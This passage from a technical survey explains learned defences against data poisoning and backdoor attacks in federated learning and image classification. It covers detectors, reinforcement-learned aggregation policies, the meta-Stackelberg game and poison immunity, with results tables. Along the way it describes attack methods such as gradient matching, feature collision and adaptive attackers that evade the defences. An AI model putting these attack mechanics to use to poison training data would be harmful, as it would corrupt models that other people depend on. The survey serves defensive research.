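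So the rule has learned to treat certain variations in certain layers as suspicious, rather than relying on a general property of malicious updates such as length or direction. Which variations and layers it has learned depends on the model's architecture and on the attack. This explains how it can detect an attack that changes only a small part of a long vector, but a different attack may change parts to which the encoders give little weight. Since some contamination is accidental, Wan and Chen suggest using the same information to tell a suspected client what seems to be wrong with its data.

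### The data behind the simulation

Wan and Chen ran their simulations on "the test set in the server" and reported the global model's accuracy on "the test set". The paper describes only one test set for each task, so the aggregation network appears to have learned from updates computed on the same images later used to evaluate it.

This probably had little effect on the accuracy figures, because the network only sets the clients' weights and cannot teach the global model the right answer for a particular image. The attack success rates are more likely to be affected, because the simulated attackers stamped the trigger on images that also appear in the final measurement. Using half the test set for the simulation and the other half for measurement would remove the doubt.

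The data came from the CIFAR-10 test set, which contains 10,000 images collected and labelled in the same way as the clients' images. That is 50 times as many as the 200 root images in the meta-Stackelberg defence described earlier. The results therefore apply to a server with a large, representative dataset, and Wan and Chen did not test how quickly the protection declines with less data.

### Detectors trained only on honest updates

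A year earlier, *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) had proposed a detector that needs no simulated attacks. The server trains the task model on public data and records its weight vector after each step. It then trains a variational autoencoder on a random sample of the vectors' coordinates. This neural network compresses its input to 100 numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Because it is trained only on honest examples, it reconstructs similar vectors well and unusual ones badly.

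In each round of real training, the server computes the reconstruction error of every client's update and excludes updates with above-average error. The table gives the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clients that are malicious with the share of malicious clients that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters from 3,500 writers, and Sentiment140 contains tweets.

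| Attack | MNIST | FEMNIST | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to updates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reversed signs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The detector was almost perfect against crude attacks and somewhat weaker against backdoors. Li, Cheng and colleagues argue that small changes to an update do little harm and large ones are easy to detect. The attack by Baruch and colleagues described earlier is a strong counterexample, because its changes stay within the normal spread of honest updates but still ruined accuracy or planted backdoors. Wan and Chen raise the related objection that some backdoors alter only a very small region of the model. A random sample of coordinates may contain little of that region.

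The threshold has weaknesses too. Attackers can influence it, although Li, Cheng and colleagues point out that they cannot know it in advance, because it depends on all the updates in the round. Suppose seven honest clients have a reconstruction error of 1, two attackers have an error of 5, and a third attacker sends nonsense with an error of 1,000. The average is about 102, so the server excludes only the third attacker. When nobody attacks, the server still excludes every client with an above-average error, but Li, Cheng and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy very little.

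Later detectors of this kind differ mainly in how they obtain honest examples. In *FIDELIS* (2025), each client trains its own detector, so nobody has to trust a central one. The client trains a model on public data and summarises the gradients (the parameter changes computed during training) in 45 statistics. It repeats this for other simulated clients until it has enough examples to train an isolation forest, an algorithm that finds points that are easy to separate from the rest.

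GShield, which learns from opening rounds assumed to be free of attackers, needs no public data. Sameera and colleagues tested it against label flipping and measured the share of examples from the attacked class that the model still recognised. On CIC-Darknet2020, a dataset of network traffic, this share was 76.8% with GShield when 25% of clients were malicious and the first five rounds were clean. It was below 1% with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and a clustering defence called FLAME. The advantage was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, where GShield reached 92.3% and the trimmed mean 88.8%. A longer clean period did not always help, and with 15 clean rounds the share on the network data fell to 62.3%. In all these tests the attackers joined only after the clean rounds, so the results do not show how GShield performs when attackers are present in the opening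 rounds.

Detectors trained only on honest updates treat any unusual update as suspicious, even if it comes from an honest client with unusual data. Labelled examples of attacks, such as Wan and Chen's, can help a network tell malicious updates from harmless unusual ones.

### AdaAggRL: learning how much to trust each sign

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, combined hand-chosen warning signs with a rule learned in simulation. Their system, AdaAggRL, is based on the observation that an honest client trains on the same data throughout, so its updates should imply roughly the same data each time, while an attacker's updates usually do not.

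To check this, the server reconstructs 16 images from each client's update, by adjusting artificial images until they would produce a similar update. A pre-trained neural network converts the images into features, and the server compares sets of features with a statistical distance d called maximum mean discrepancy. It turns the distance into a similarity:

S = 2 cos(tanh(d/2)) − 1

Identical sets have a similarity of 1, and a distance of 1 gives about 0.79. The server computes four signs for every client.

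- How closely the reconstructed images reproduce the client's update, which indicates whether the other three signs are reliable.
- The similarity between the client's current data and its data from the last time it took part.
- The similarity between the client's current data and the average over all participating clients.
- The similarity between the client's earlier data and that average.

A program trained by reinforcement learning then chooses five numbers in each round. Four are weights that set how much each sign counts towards a client's score, and the fifth sets a cutoff as a fraction of the highest score. The server ignores clients below the cutoff. It also keeps a count of each client's offences, adding one when the client falls below the cutoff and subtracting one when it does not. It divides a client's influence by a constant λ for each offence, so with λ = 2, a client with three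 offences has an eighth of its normal influence. The program's reward is the reduction in the global model's loss.

This program has much less to learn than Wan and Chen's encoders. It doesn't take the updates themselves as input, so it can't learn to depend on the traces that one trigger leaves in one layer. But the four signs are still a designer's guess about how attackers behave, as in the fixed rules, and training can only adjust how the server uses them.

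Wang and colleagues tested the system with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds; random guessing would give 10%. In explicit boosting, attackers train on a harmful objective and enlarge the resulting update. The learned attack comes from a program trained on a simulation of the server.

| Aggregation rule | Explicit boosting | IPM | LMP | Learned attack |
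|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 44.8% | 73.1% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| Norm clipping | 10.0% | 65.9% | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| Krum | 72.4% | 70.3% | 72.8% | 9.0% |
| FLTrust | 57.9% | 67.1% | 73.1% | 64.5% |
| AdaAggRL | 74.5% | 75.0% | 75.8% | 75.3% |

AdaAggRL was only slightly better than the best fixed rule against the first three attacks, but much better against the learned attack. The order of training matters for that result, because the defender trained last. The attacker first practised against the other defences, and the defender trained against the resulting attack. The attacker then improved its method against that defence, and the defender trained again before the final test. A real attacker could study the finished defence and adjust once more. Wang and colleagues suggest it could do this by searching for harmful updates that keep the reconstructed data stable from round to round.

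The experiments measured only overall accuracy, so they do not show whether the system stops backdoors. Reconstructing images also raises the privacy problem discussed earlier. Wang and colleagues reply that they stop the reconstruction after 30 steps, too early for recognisable images to form. The reconstruction roughly doubled the time per round on CIFAR-10, from 3.6 seconds with FLTrust to 7.2 seconds, although Krum took 8.7 seconds.

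### Learned rules since 2025

Rules trained on simulated attacks are still a minority. None of the 17 defences in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues works this way, so it does not compare learned rules with fixed ones under the same 15 attacks.

Some recent systems learn the clients' weights during real training, without first training on simulated attacks. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) presents an algorithm that optimizes the weights and the global model's parameters jointly, alternating between finding the best weights for the current model and improving the model with those weights. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) introduces FedAOT, which adjusts the weights using feedback from validation data and is meant for untargeted attacks and label flipping. However, validation data would not reveal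 a backdoor unless they included the trigger.

*Buffer is All You Need* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FLBuff, a defence against backdoors that is closer to Wan and Chen's approach. It trains an encoder on labelled honest and malicious updates. The malicious examples all come from one attack, BadNets, in which every attacker stamps the same trigger on its images. Lyu and colleagues chose such a narrow training set because they hypothesise that differences between clients' data push honest updates a short way out in all directions, while a backdoor moves updates a long way in one direction. An encoder that leaves a wide empty zone around the honest updates should therefore keep out other backdoors as well.

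The server first adds each client's update to the global model and feeds a small set of auxiliary data through the result. It records the activations of the second-to-last layer, which describe how the updated model represents those inputs. The encoder turns these activations into a vector z. For each pair of honest updates i and j, its training loss is

L = −log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / ( exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) + Σₘ exp(zᵢ·zₘ/τ) ) ]

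where m runs over the malicious updates and τ is a constant. The loss falls as honest updates move closer together and further from malicious ones. It does not require malicious updates to resemble each other, which suits a defence meant to reject several kinds.

In real training, each client's update "votes" for the half of the clients whose representations are nearest to its own, and the server weights each client by the exponential of the votes it receives. Suppose there are ten clients, eight of them honest, and each of the ten casts five votes. If the two attackers receive votes only from each other, they have one vote each, and the remaining 48 votes give the honest clients an average of six each. The attackers' combined weight is about 0.2%. The formula also penalises honest clients with unusual data. An honest client that received three votes would have a twentieth of the weight of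 one with six.

Lyu and colleagues tested one trained encoder per task against four backdoor attacks, on three image datasets and one text dataset. They divided the data among clients in six ways, one equal and five unequal, although the encoder had trained only on equal divisions. The attack success rate was at most 1.42% in all 96 combinations of attack, dataset and division. The training examples did not include three of the four attacks: the distributed backdoor, an attack that enlarges the malicious updates, and a backdoor version of Baruch and colleagues' method. Replacing the auxiliary data with a related public dataset, such as CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10, raised the rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points, so a server would not need a sample of its clients' data for this part of the method.

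These numbers are much better than Wan and Chen's, but the attacks seem to have been easier to stop. In these tests, the distributed backdoor succeeded only 1.25% of the time against FLTrust on equally divided CIFAR-10 data, whereas a backdoor succeeded 100% of the time against it in the meta-Stackelberg experiments. All the test attacks were also backdoors, so the results don't cover attacks meant to lower overall accuracy.

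Lyu and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to the defence by training their backdoor while keeping both the update and its activations close to the honest average. The highest attack success rate was 1.86%, on Fashion-MNIST. These attackers imitated the activations that go into the encoder but did not optimise against the trained encoder itself, which would be a harder test.

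## Learning a defence policy against simulated attackers

Wan and Chen's network sets each client's weight. The meta-Stackelberg defence, which Li and colleagues presented in 2024, keeps three standard protections and learns how strongly to apply each one in every round. It trains in the simulation described earlier, then keeps learning during the first rounds of real training.

Learning the settings is worthwhile because a single fixed setting may not work. Li and colleagues tried several settings by hand against the distributed backdoor attack (DBA). One of the protections they tried was neuron clipping, which limits how strongly individual neurons in the finished model can respond.

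| Protection and setting | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping, limit 0.2 | 63.1% | 99.9% |
| Norm clipping, limit 0.1 | 51.9% | 69.9% |
| Norm clipping, limit 0.05 | 36.1% | 43.9% |
| Neuron clipping, range 10 | 62.2% | 99.7% |
| Neuron clipping, range 6 | 61.4% | 99.8% |
| Neuron clipping, range 1 | 25.2% | 0.02% |

Each setting either let the backdoor through or badly damaged the model, and some did both.

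### Players, settings and rewards

Like the simulated attackers, the defender is trained with reinforcement learning. Its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state of the system, is a neural network. Each step is one round of federated learning.

The Stackelberg game is played between the server, which is the defender, and a single attacker who controls all the malicious clients. The defender leads by committing to a policy, and the attacker follows with its best response.

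The state is the current global model, but both players' networks take only its last two hidden layers as input. Unlike the defender, the attacker also knows which of the clients chosen for the round are its own.

The defender's action consists of three numbers.

- The norm threshold is the limit for norm clipping.
- The trimming rate sets how many values the server discards when it computes the trimmed mean.
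- The last number controls a protection for the finished model. It is either the range for neuron clipping or a pruning rate, which determines how many suspicious neurons the server removes.

In the earlier example with one parameter, nine honest clients sent +1 and an attacker sent −20. A threshold of 2 turns −20 into −2, and the average becomes 0.7. If the server also discards one value from each end, the average is 1. But a threshold of 0.5 would halve every honest update and slow training. The policy has to find the least strict settings that still counter the attack. Unlike Wan and Chen's network, it cannot single out a client, because all three settings apply to every client.

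The rewards depend on the attack. Let M be the model's loss on ordinary data, which is low when the model does its proper task well. In an untargeted attack, the attacker's reward is M and the defender's is −M. For backdoors, let B be the loss on images with the trigger when the attacker's label counts as the right answer, so that B is low when the backdoor works. With equal weights, the default in the 2023 technical report, the rewards are:

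defender: −½M + ½B

attacker: −½M − ½B

A backdoor attacker wants ordinary accuracy to stay high, because a visible drop would give the attack away.

In *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, a workshop paper by Pan, Li and colleagues (2023) on an earlier version of the defence, the server applies neuron clipping or pruning only once, at the end of training. But each round's reward is calculated on the model as it would be after this step, so the defender can accept some contamination during training if clipping or pruning will remove it later.

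### Two ways to prepare for an unknown attack

Pan and colleagues start with a known, fixed attack, where only the defender has anything to learn, and then add two complications. If the attacker adjusts to the defence, the problem becomes a game. If the defender doesn't know which type of attacker it faces, it can only assign a probability to each type, which makes the game Bayesian.

Let ψ be the weights of the defence policy, φ the weights of the attacker's policy and ξ the attack type. J_D(ψ, φ, ξ) is the defender's expected total reward over all rounds, with later rounds counting slightly less, and J_A is the attacker's. The standard solution is the Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium:

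choose ψ to maximise E_ξ[ J_D(ψ, φ*_ξ, ξ) ],

where φ*_ξ maximises J_A(ψ, φ, ξ).

E_ξ is the average over attack types, weighted by their probabilities, and φ*_ξ is the best response of an attacker of type ξ. The defender learns the single policy that does best on average and uses it throughout. This ignores evidence about the attacker's type that the defender could get from the global model, which changes differently under different attacks.

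Li and colleagues propose a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium, which takes account of what the defender will learn. Let τ be the record of some observed rounds, and g(τ) an estimate from that record of the direction in which ψ should change to increase the reward. The defender will take a step of size η in that direction, from ψ to ψ′ = ψ + η g(τ). The objective becomes:

choose ψ to maximise E_ξ E_τ[ J_D(ψ′, φ*_ξ, ξ) ],

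where φ*_ξ maximises E_τ[ J_A(ψ′, φ, ξ) ].

The defender now judges a starting policy by how well it does after adaptation, and the attacker responds to the adapted policy.

The two solutions can differ greatly. Suppose that the defence has a single setting x and that two fixed attacks are equally likely. The damage is x² under attack A and 4(x − 10)² under attack B. The best fixed compromise is x = 8, where the damage averages 40. If the defender can take one gradient step of size 0.1 after the attack begins, x moves from 8 to 6.4 under A or 9.6 under B, and the average damage falls to 20.8. The best starting point for that step is x = 2, from which x moves to 1.6 under A or 8.4 under B, and the average damage is 6.4.

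Starting close to A's best setting helps because the defender corrects itself slowly under A but quickly under B, where mistakes have large effects. However, x = 2 is a very bad setting for a defender that never adapts, with average damage of 130.

### The training algorithm

The defender looks for such a starting policy in simulation, by repeating four steps.

1. Sample a batch of attack types from the attack domain.
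2. For each type, copy the starting policy and improve the copy over several gradient steps, using simulated rounds under that attack.
3. Hold each improved copy fixed and let the attacker of that type train against it.
4. Work out how the defence should change in view of the improved attackers, average the changes over all sampled types, and update the starting policy.

In the experiments, Li and colleagues repeated this 100 times with ten sampled attacks each time, and gave both players ten gradient steps per attack. On CIFAR-10, each sampled attack ran for 500 rounds, making half a million simulated rounds in total. The untargeted attackers had already trained against Krum and against a combination of norm clipping and the median, and the backdoor attackers against norm clipping and neuron clipping or pruning.

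The fourth step takes a lot of computation to do exactly. The starting policy affects the result through the adaptation step, so the exact calculation needs second derivatives. For a policy network, this means estimating a large matrix of them (the Hessian) from noisy simulated runs. Li and colleagues call this exact version debiased meta-learning, but in their experiments they used Reptile, a simpler method that leaves the matrix out. The defender calculates the ordinary gradient at the adapted policy and applies it to the starting policy. With several adaptation steps, the defender moves the starting policy towards the average of the adapted ones.

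Reptile's answer is biased, but usually in a useful direction. In the example above, a one-step version that uses the gradients at the adapted settings would stop at x = 5, where the average damage after adaptation is 10, compared with 6.4 for the exact method and 20.8 for the fixed compromise. It stays too close to attack B's best setting because it leaves out how much faster the defender will correct itself under B.

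Li and colleagues also trained a version called meta-RL, which omits the third step. Its simulated attackers use published methods such as IPM and never change. It needs less computation, but it adapted only slowly to a trained attacker on MNIST and failed against one on CIFAR-10.

### Adapting during real training

When real training begins, the server uses the starting policy to choose the three settings, watches how the global model changes, and updates the policy. It does this for the first 50 of 500 rounds on MNIST and the first 100 of 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues note that a server often waits up to ten minutes for its clients to respond, which leaves time for the updates. Afterwards, the server still uses the policy to choose new settings in each round, which takes little computation and no test data.

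The server updates the policy using a reward that depends on losses it cannot measure directly, because the clients keep their data. It estimates these losses by testing the global model on the simulation's generated images and triggers. It can also add images and possible triggers inferred from real training. It reconstructs 32 images per round from the updates and removes noise from them with a neural network. To find possible triggers, it runs Neural Cleanse, which searches for a pattern to which the model is unusually sensitive, since such a pattern may be the trigger of a real backdoor.

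The estimate can be inaccurate as long as it is higher for better settings. Errors matter more when they hide a whole kind of damage. If the test images contain no 3s, for instance, the server cannot detect that an attack has ruined the model's recognition of 3s.

Reconstructed images and triggers made the defence steadier against a trained backdoor attacker on CIFAR-10. Without them, a defender that did not know the target label was unstable, because its policy sometimes guarded against the wrong label even after adapting. When the defender did not know the trigger, the reconstructions allowed it to remove nearly 70% of the backdoor's effect.

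Adaptation also depends on attackers acting early. The server chose ten of 100 clients per round, and in most backdoor experiments five clients were malicious. Under random selection, about 58% of rounds would contain no attacker, so a defender adapting for 100 rounds would see the attack in only about 42. An attacker could also behave honestly until the adaptation period ended, so that the policy adapted only to clean training. Li and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

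### Results against single attacks

The main CIFAR-10 comparison uses meta-RL, the version whose simulated attackers never change. Its attack domain contained clean training, IPM, LMP, the single-pattern backdoor (BFL) and DBA, so it was trained against every attack in the test. An appendix passage lists a different domain with no backdoors, but the main text and a summary table both give the one above.

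The table shows accuracy after 500 rounds. For the two backdoors, the attack success rate follows the slash.

| Attack | Plain mean | FLTrust | Norm clipping + median | FLTrust + neuron clipping | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 71.4% | 52.8% | 71.0% | 70.5% |
| IPM | 13.7% | 68.3% | 51.7% | 66.6% | 68.6% |
| LMP | 11.2% | 70.7% | 51.4% | 70.8% | 71.1% |
| BFL | 71.4% / 100% | 71.5% / 100% | 52.0% / 53.4% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 71.1% / 1.4% |
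| DBA | 70.1% / 78.2% | 70.1% / 80.5% | 49.4% / 62.6% | 66.2% / 99.5% | 67.0% / 28.4% |

Against IPM and LMP, the learned policy was no more than half a percentage point better than the best alternative. Li and colleagues fixed the random seeds and gave no measure of variation, so differences this small are weak evidence that the learned policy is better. An operator worried only about untargeted attacks could use FLTrust and skip the simulation.

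The policy's advantage is that it stops backdoors without advance warning of them. Under DBA, it cut the attack success rate to 28.4%, compared with 80.5% for FLTrust, but lowered accuracy by about three points. That is a large improvement, though the success rate is still well above the roughly 10% measured on a clean model.

The result for BFL is less clear. FLTrust with neuron clipping held its attack success rate to 10.6%, the same as with no backdoor. But the accuracy and attack success rate for this combination match those with no attack to four decimal places. That would be odd if the attack had really run, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

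The full version, in which attackers respond, has fewer published figures. Li and colleagues tested it on MNIST against a backdoor attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the same kind used in its simulated training. The attack success rate was 21.0% after 250 rounds, compared with 99.0% for Krum and 89.9% for CRFL, a defence that clips the model's parameters and adds noise. DBA, an attack not included in the simulations, had a success rate of 22.6% against this version and 21.5% against CRFL. Li and colleagues do not give accuracy for these runs, so the defence's effect on it is unclear. In a separate MNIST test against a trained untargeted attacker, accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 90.2% for plain averaging with no attack.

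### Removing one stage of training

Li and colleagues also tested the defence under IPM with one stage missing. In one test, the server used the starting policy from the simulation without adapting it. In the other, it skipped the simulation and adapted a random policy during real training.

| Defence | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 90.2% | 70.8% |
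| Simulation and adaptation | 89.5% | 68.6% |
| Simulation only | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Adaptation only | 41.3% | 37.6% |

The second row combines results from two of the earlier tests. The MNIST figure is for the full version, and the CIFAR-10 figure is for meta-RL.

On CIFAR-10, the policy that never adapted did slightly worse than plain averaging, which reached 13.7% under the same attack. An ordinary trimmed mean reached 65.4%. A server that cannot adapt its policy during training should therefore use a fixed rule instead.

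Li and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the simulation and the real system. The objective is probably another cause, because a starting policy trained to improve quickly may perform poorly before it improves, as with x = 2 in the example. The other failure occurred because 50 or 100 rounds are not enough to learn a policy from scratch. Both tests used only IPM, so it is unclear how much each stage contributes against backdoors.

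### The convergence theorem

Li and colleagues prove that the exact training algorithm reaches an approximate first-order equilibrium, at which neither player can gain much from a small change of policy. Roughly, the gradient of each player's objective has a length of at most ε. This is a weaker condition than a true equilibrium, but Pan and colleagues note that the conditions for even a local equilibrium may have no solution. A first-order equilibrium with ε = 0 exists if the sets of possible policies are bounded, closed and convex.

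To reach a given ε, the algorithm needs a number of updates to the starting policy proportional to 1/ε², and each update needs a number of simulated runs proportional to 1/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many updates and 16 times as many runs per update, or 64 times as many runs in total. The number of attacker steps per update grows only with log(1/ε).

The proof requires smooth objectives, bounded gradients and accurate gradient estimates, which are common assumptions in this kind of analysis. It also makes two assumptions that are more specific.

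The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition concerns the attacker's training. Let L_A(φ) be the attacker's expected reward against an adapted defence. For some constant μ > 0, every φ must satisfy

max L_A − L_A(φ) ≤ ‖∇L_A(φ)‖² / (2μ).

The left side is how far the attacker is from its best possible result, and the right side is small when the gradient is small. With μ = 0.5 and a gradient of length 0.1, the attacker can be at most 0.01 below its best. The condition rules out weak strategies that no small change would improve. If the condition fails, a simulated attacker can get stuck in such a strategy, and the defender will train against an opponent that is weaker than it appears.

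Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for the condition here, and rely on experimental evidence from related reinforcement-learning problems. The condition also applies only to changes in the attacker's policy, so the defender may still end up with a starting policy that is locally optimal but poor overall.

The other assumption is strict competition. The defender's reward r_D and the attacker's reward r_A must satisfy

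r_D = c r_A + d, with c < 0,

so that whatever helps one player hurts the other in fixed proportion. The assumption simplifies the defender's gradient. A change in the defence affects the defender's reward directly, and also indirectly by changing the attacker's best response. The indirect part would normally require the attacker's second derivatives. Under strict competition, however, the attacker's best response is also the worst case for the defender. At that point, a tiny change in the attack makes no difference to the defender's reward, so the indirect part is zero.

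Untargeted attacks satisfy this assumption, since the rewards are M and −M. Pan and colleagues state that backdoor attacks satisfy it too, but the main text of the 2024 paper makes the claim only for untargeted attacks. The assumption fails with the backdoor rewards given above, because if M falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and B stays the same, both players gain 0.1. Removing M from the attacker's reward would not fix this, because the defender's reward would still depend on it. The assumption would hold only if the attacker wanted lower accuracy in the same proportion as the defender wants higher accuracy, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed also wants higher accuracy.

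The theorem thus gives no guarantee for pure backdoor attacks, and the simplified gradient can leave out part of the effect of the attacker's response. The experiments also depart from the theorem because they use Reptile instead of the exact method and train the attacker for a fixed ten steps instead of a number that grows as ε shrinks. The evidence that the defence works against backdoors is therefore experimental.

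### Later work on learned defence policies

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) uses a similar idea, but its program adjusts the server's trust in individual clients. In each round, the program receives three signals about every client: the direction of its update, the update's length, and the update's effect on accuracy on a small validation set. The server combines these with its earlier estimates about the client, and the program chooses whether to raise, lower or keep the trust scores that determine the clients' weights. The program is rewarded partly for penalising clients that really are malicious, which a server can check only in a simulation.

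Palit tested the method against a backdoor on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, 20% of them malicious and half taking part in each round. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 61.5% and the attack success rate 41.4%. With three other ways of choosing the actions, including random choice, accuracy was only about 16%. But the server was barely better than chance at telling malicious clients from honest ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Palit did not compare the method with the meta-Stackelberg defence, and the set-ups differ too much to compare the figures directly.

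*Client-Level Defense Placement for Adversarially Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ambreth, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) uses the leader-follower game to decide which clients to protect when many clients jointly train a program by reinforcement learning. The defender chooses where to place the defences, anticipating how the attacker will respond. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently, so the defender checks all the options in small systems and searches among promising candidates in large ones. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, this worked better than choosing clients at random or with two common trial-and-error methods. It also worked alongside defences on the server.

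## Creating poisons while the model trains

A developer who trains an image classifier on pictures from the web can use pseudo-attacks even without clients to score or updates to clip. The developer creates poisoned images during training and teaches the model to give the right answers in spite of them. This builds the protection into the model, so the developer needs no separate detector. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) proposed this method in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* and called it poison immunity.

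This defence adapts adversarial training, a standard defence against attackers who make small changes to a test image so that a trained model misclassifies it. In ordinary adversarial training, developers alter each training image in the most harmful way they can find and train the model on the result with the correct label. Poisoning is harder to simulate because the harm appears only after training and on a different image from the ones the attacker changed.

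### The attacker's problem and the defender's

Suppose an attacker wants a model to label one particular photo of a dog as a bird. The attacker cannot touch that photo, but can make small changes to some of the bird photos in the training set. Let x_t be the dog photo, y_t the label "bird" and x_p the altered bird photos. Let θ(x_p) be the parameters that result from training on data that include them. With L as the model's loss, the attacker's problem has two levels:

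choose x_p to minimise L(x_t, y_t, θ(x_p)),

where θ(x_p) minimises the total loss on the training set.

To judge a single change exactly, the attacker would have to train a whole model. Published attacks therefore use shortcuts.

- Feature collision attacks, such as Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope, alter the poisons until the network represents them internally in almost the same way as the target. When the model learns that the poisons are birds, it applies the label to the target too.
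- Gradient matching alters the poisons so that training on them moves the parameters in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would.
- MetaPoison simulates a few steps of the victim's training and chooses the changes that work best at the end of them.
- The hidden-trigger backdoor makes the poisons resemble, in the network's internal representation, images that carry a small patch. The poisons do not show the patch, but at test time it sets off the backdoor.

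The defender can also change the training images, by an amount Δ. If it knew what the attacker had done, it could simply reverse the changes. Because it does not know the target, it prepares for targets drawn at random from the data:

choose Δ from S to maximise the average over (x_t, y_t) of [ min over x_p of L(x_t, y_t, θ(x_p + Δ)) ],

where S is the set of permitted changes. The inner part is the attacker's problem again, and the defender wants even the best attack to leave a high loss on the wrong label. In practice, Geiping and colleagues have the defender minimise the loss on the target's correct label instead. Since both sides modify the same images, the defender can use any published method of creating poisons to train the defence.

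### One step of training

The defender replaces each ordinary training step with the following procedure.

1. Draw a batch of 128 images. Assign each image to the poison group with probability s, and otherwise to the target group. At s = 0.75, about 96 images become poisons and 32 become targets.
2. Take the most common label in the poison group as the one that the simulated attacker wants for the targets.
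3. Run a poisoning attack for five steps, altering the poison images so that training on them would push the current model towards that label.
4. Put the two groups back together, with every image keeping its original label.
5. Update the model on this batch.

The model thus trains on the poisons and their correctly labelled targets at the same time. The rule for choosing the label in step 2 imitates gradient matching, which takes its poisons from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. If each target had a random label, the pushes in different directions would largely cancel out.

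Gradient matching originally took 250 steps to create its poisons. A real attacker needs that many because they must finish before the victim starts training, using their own model, and the changes must carry over to a network with different random starting parameters. The defender has the actual model in its current state, and each poison has to work for only one update. Geiping and colleagues chose five steps as a compromise between attack strength and training time. The model also trains against many of these short attacks, about 15,600 over 40 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

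Unlike the meta-Stackelberg defence, this method needs no trusted data. Some images in a batch may already contain real poison, and the defender does not have to find them. But the method relies on the labels. The attacks in the experiments alter pictures but not their labels, so the results do not cover label flipping.

Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr proposed an offline variant in a 2021 paper on facial recognition. As Geiping and colleagues describe it, the defender creates extra poisoned data once, against a fixed pre-trained model, and then trains on all the data. This avoids running an attack in every batch, but the poisons do not change as the model learns to resist them.

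### Results by attack

Geiping and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, usually over 20 runs, each with a different target or trigger. Attackers typically altered 1% of the training images, or 5% for the hidden-trigger backdoor. The defender trained a new model from scratch, fine-tuned all layers of an existing model, or retrained only its last layer. The table shows attack success rates. The last two columns compare a defence trained against the attack in that row with one trained against gradient matching, which the team considered the strongest attack.

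| Attack | Training | No defence | Practised on the same attack | Practised on gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Gradient matching (variant) | Last layer | 95% | 0% | 5% |
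| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Most of these attackers were adaptive. When the defender trained from scratch, the attacker trained its own model with the same defence and settings, then created its poisons on that model. Otherwise, the attacker had an exact copy of the defended model before retraining. Attackers who also ran the defence's procedure while creating their poisons did worse, because the constantly changing images made the poisons too hard to optimise. MetaPoison was not adaptive, because the team downloaded ready-made poisoned datasets for it.

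The number of runs limits how precise the results are. If an attack fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. The defence was also much weaker in another test, which used a feature collision attack called Convex Polytope and a network whose features came from a different dataset. In that test, the defence reduced the attack's success rate only from 90% to 40%.

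Protection against gradient matching reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3%. It also raised the training time on one graphics card from 16 minutes to 4 hours and 14 minutes, about 16 times as long. That is only an inconvenience for a small classifier, but the same increase could rule the method out for a model that takes weeks to train.

The next table compares defences against Bullseye Polytope when the developer retrains only the last layer. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are filters that remove suspicious images before training. Differentially private training adds noise to limit how much any small group of images can influence the model.

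| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 min |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 min |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 7 min |
| Differentially private training, most noise | 85% | 69.8% | 8 min |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 5% | 77.8% | 42 min |
| Poison immunity, s = 0.25 | 90% | 91.2% | 31 min |
| Poison immunity, s = 0.5 | 70% | 89.8% | 35 min |
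| Poison immunity, s = 0.75 | 10% | 88.6% | 40 min |

The filters are better here on every measure. Geiping and colleagues chose this case because it suits filters. Many poisons crowd around one target, which makes them easy to spot. They also told the spectral filter how many images were poisoned, which a real developer would not know. When the developer trained from scratch against gradient matching, poison immunity gave much stronger protection than the filters. The table also shows that s matters a great deal, since training against a simulated attacker that has only a quarter of the batch prepares the model very poorly.

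### What changes inside the model

The team plotted how defended and undefended networks represent the images. In an undefended network, the poisons of a feature collision attack gather around the target and cause the network to assign it to their class. In a defended network, they no longer gather there. If a poison does end up near the target, the defended network assigns it to the target's class despite its different training label, in effect treating it like a dog photo mislabelled "bird".

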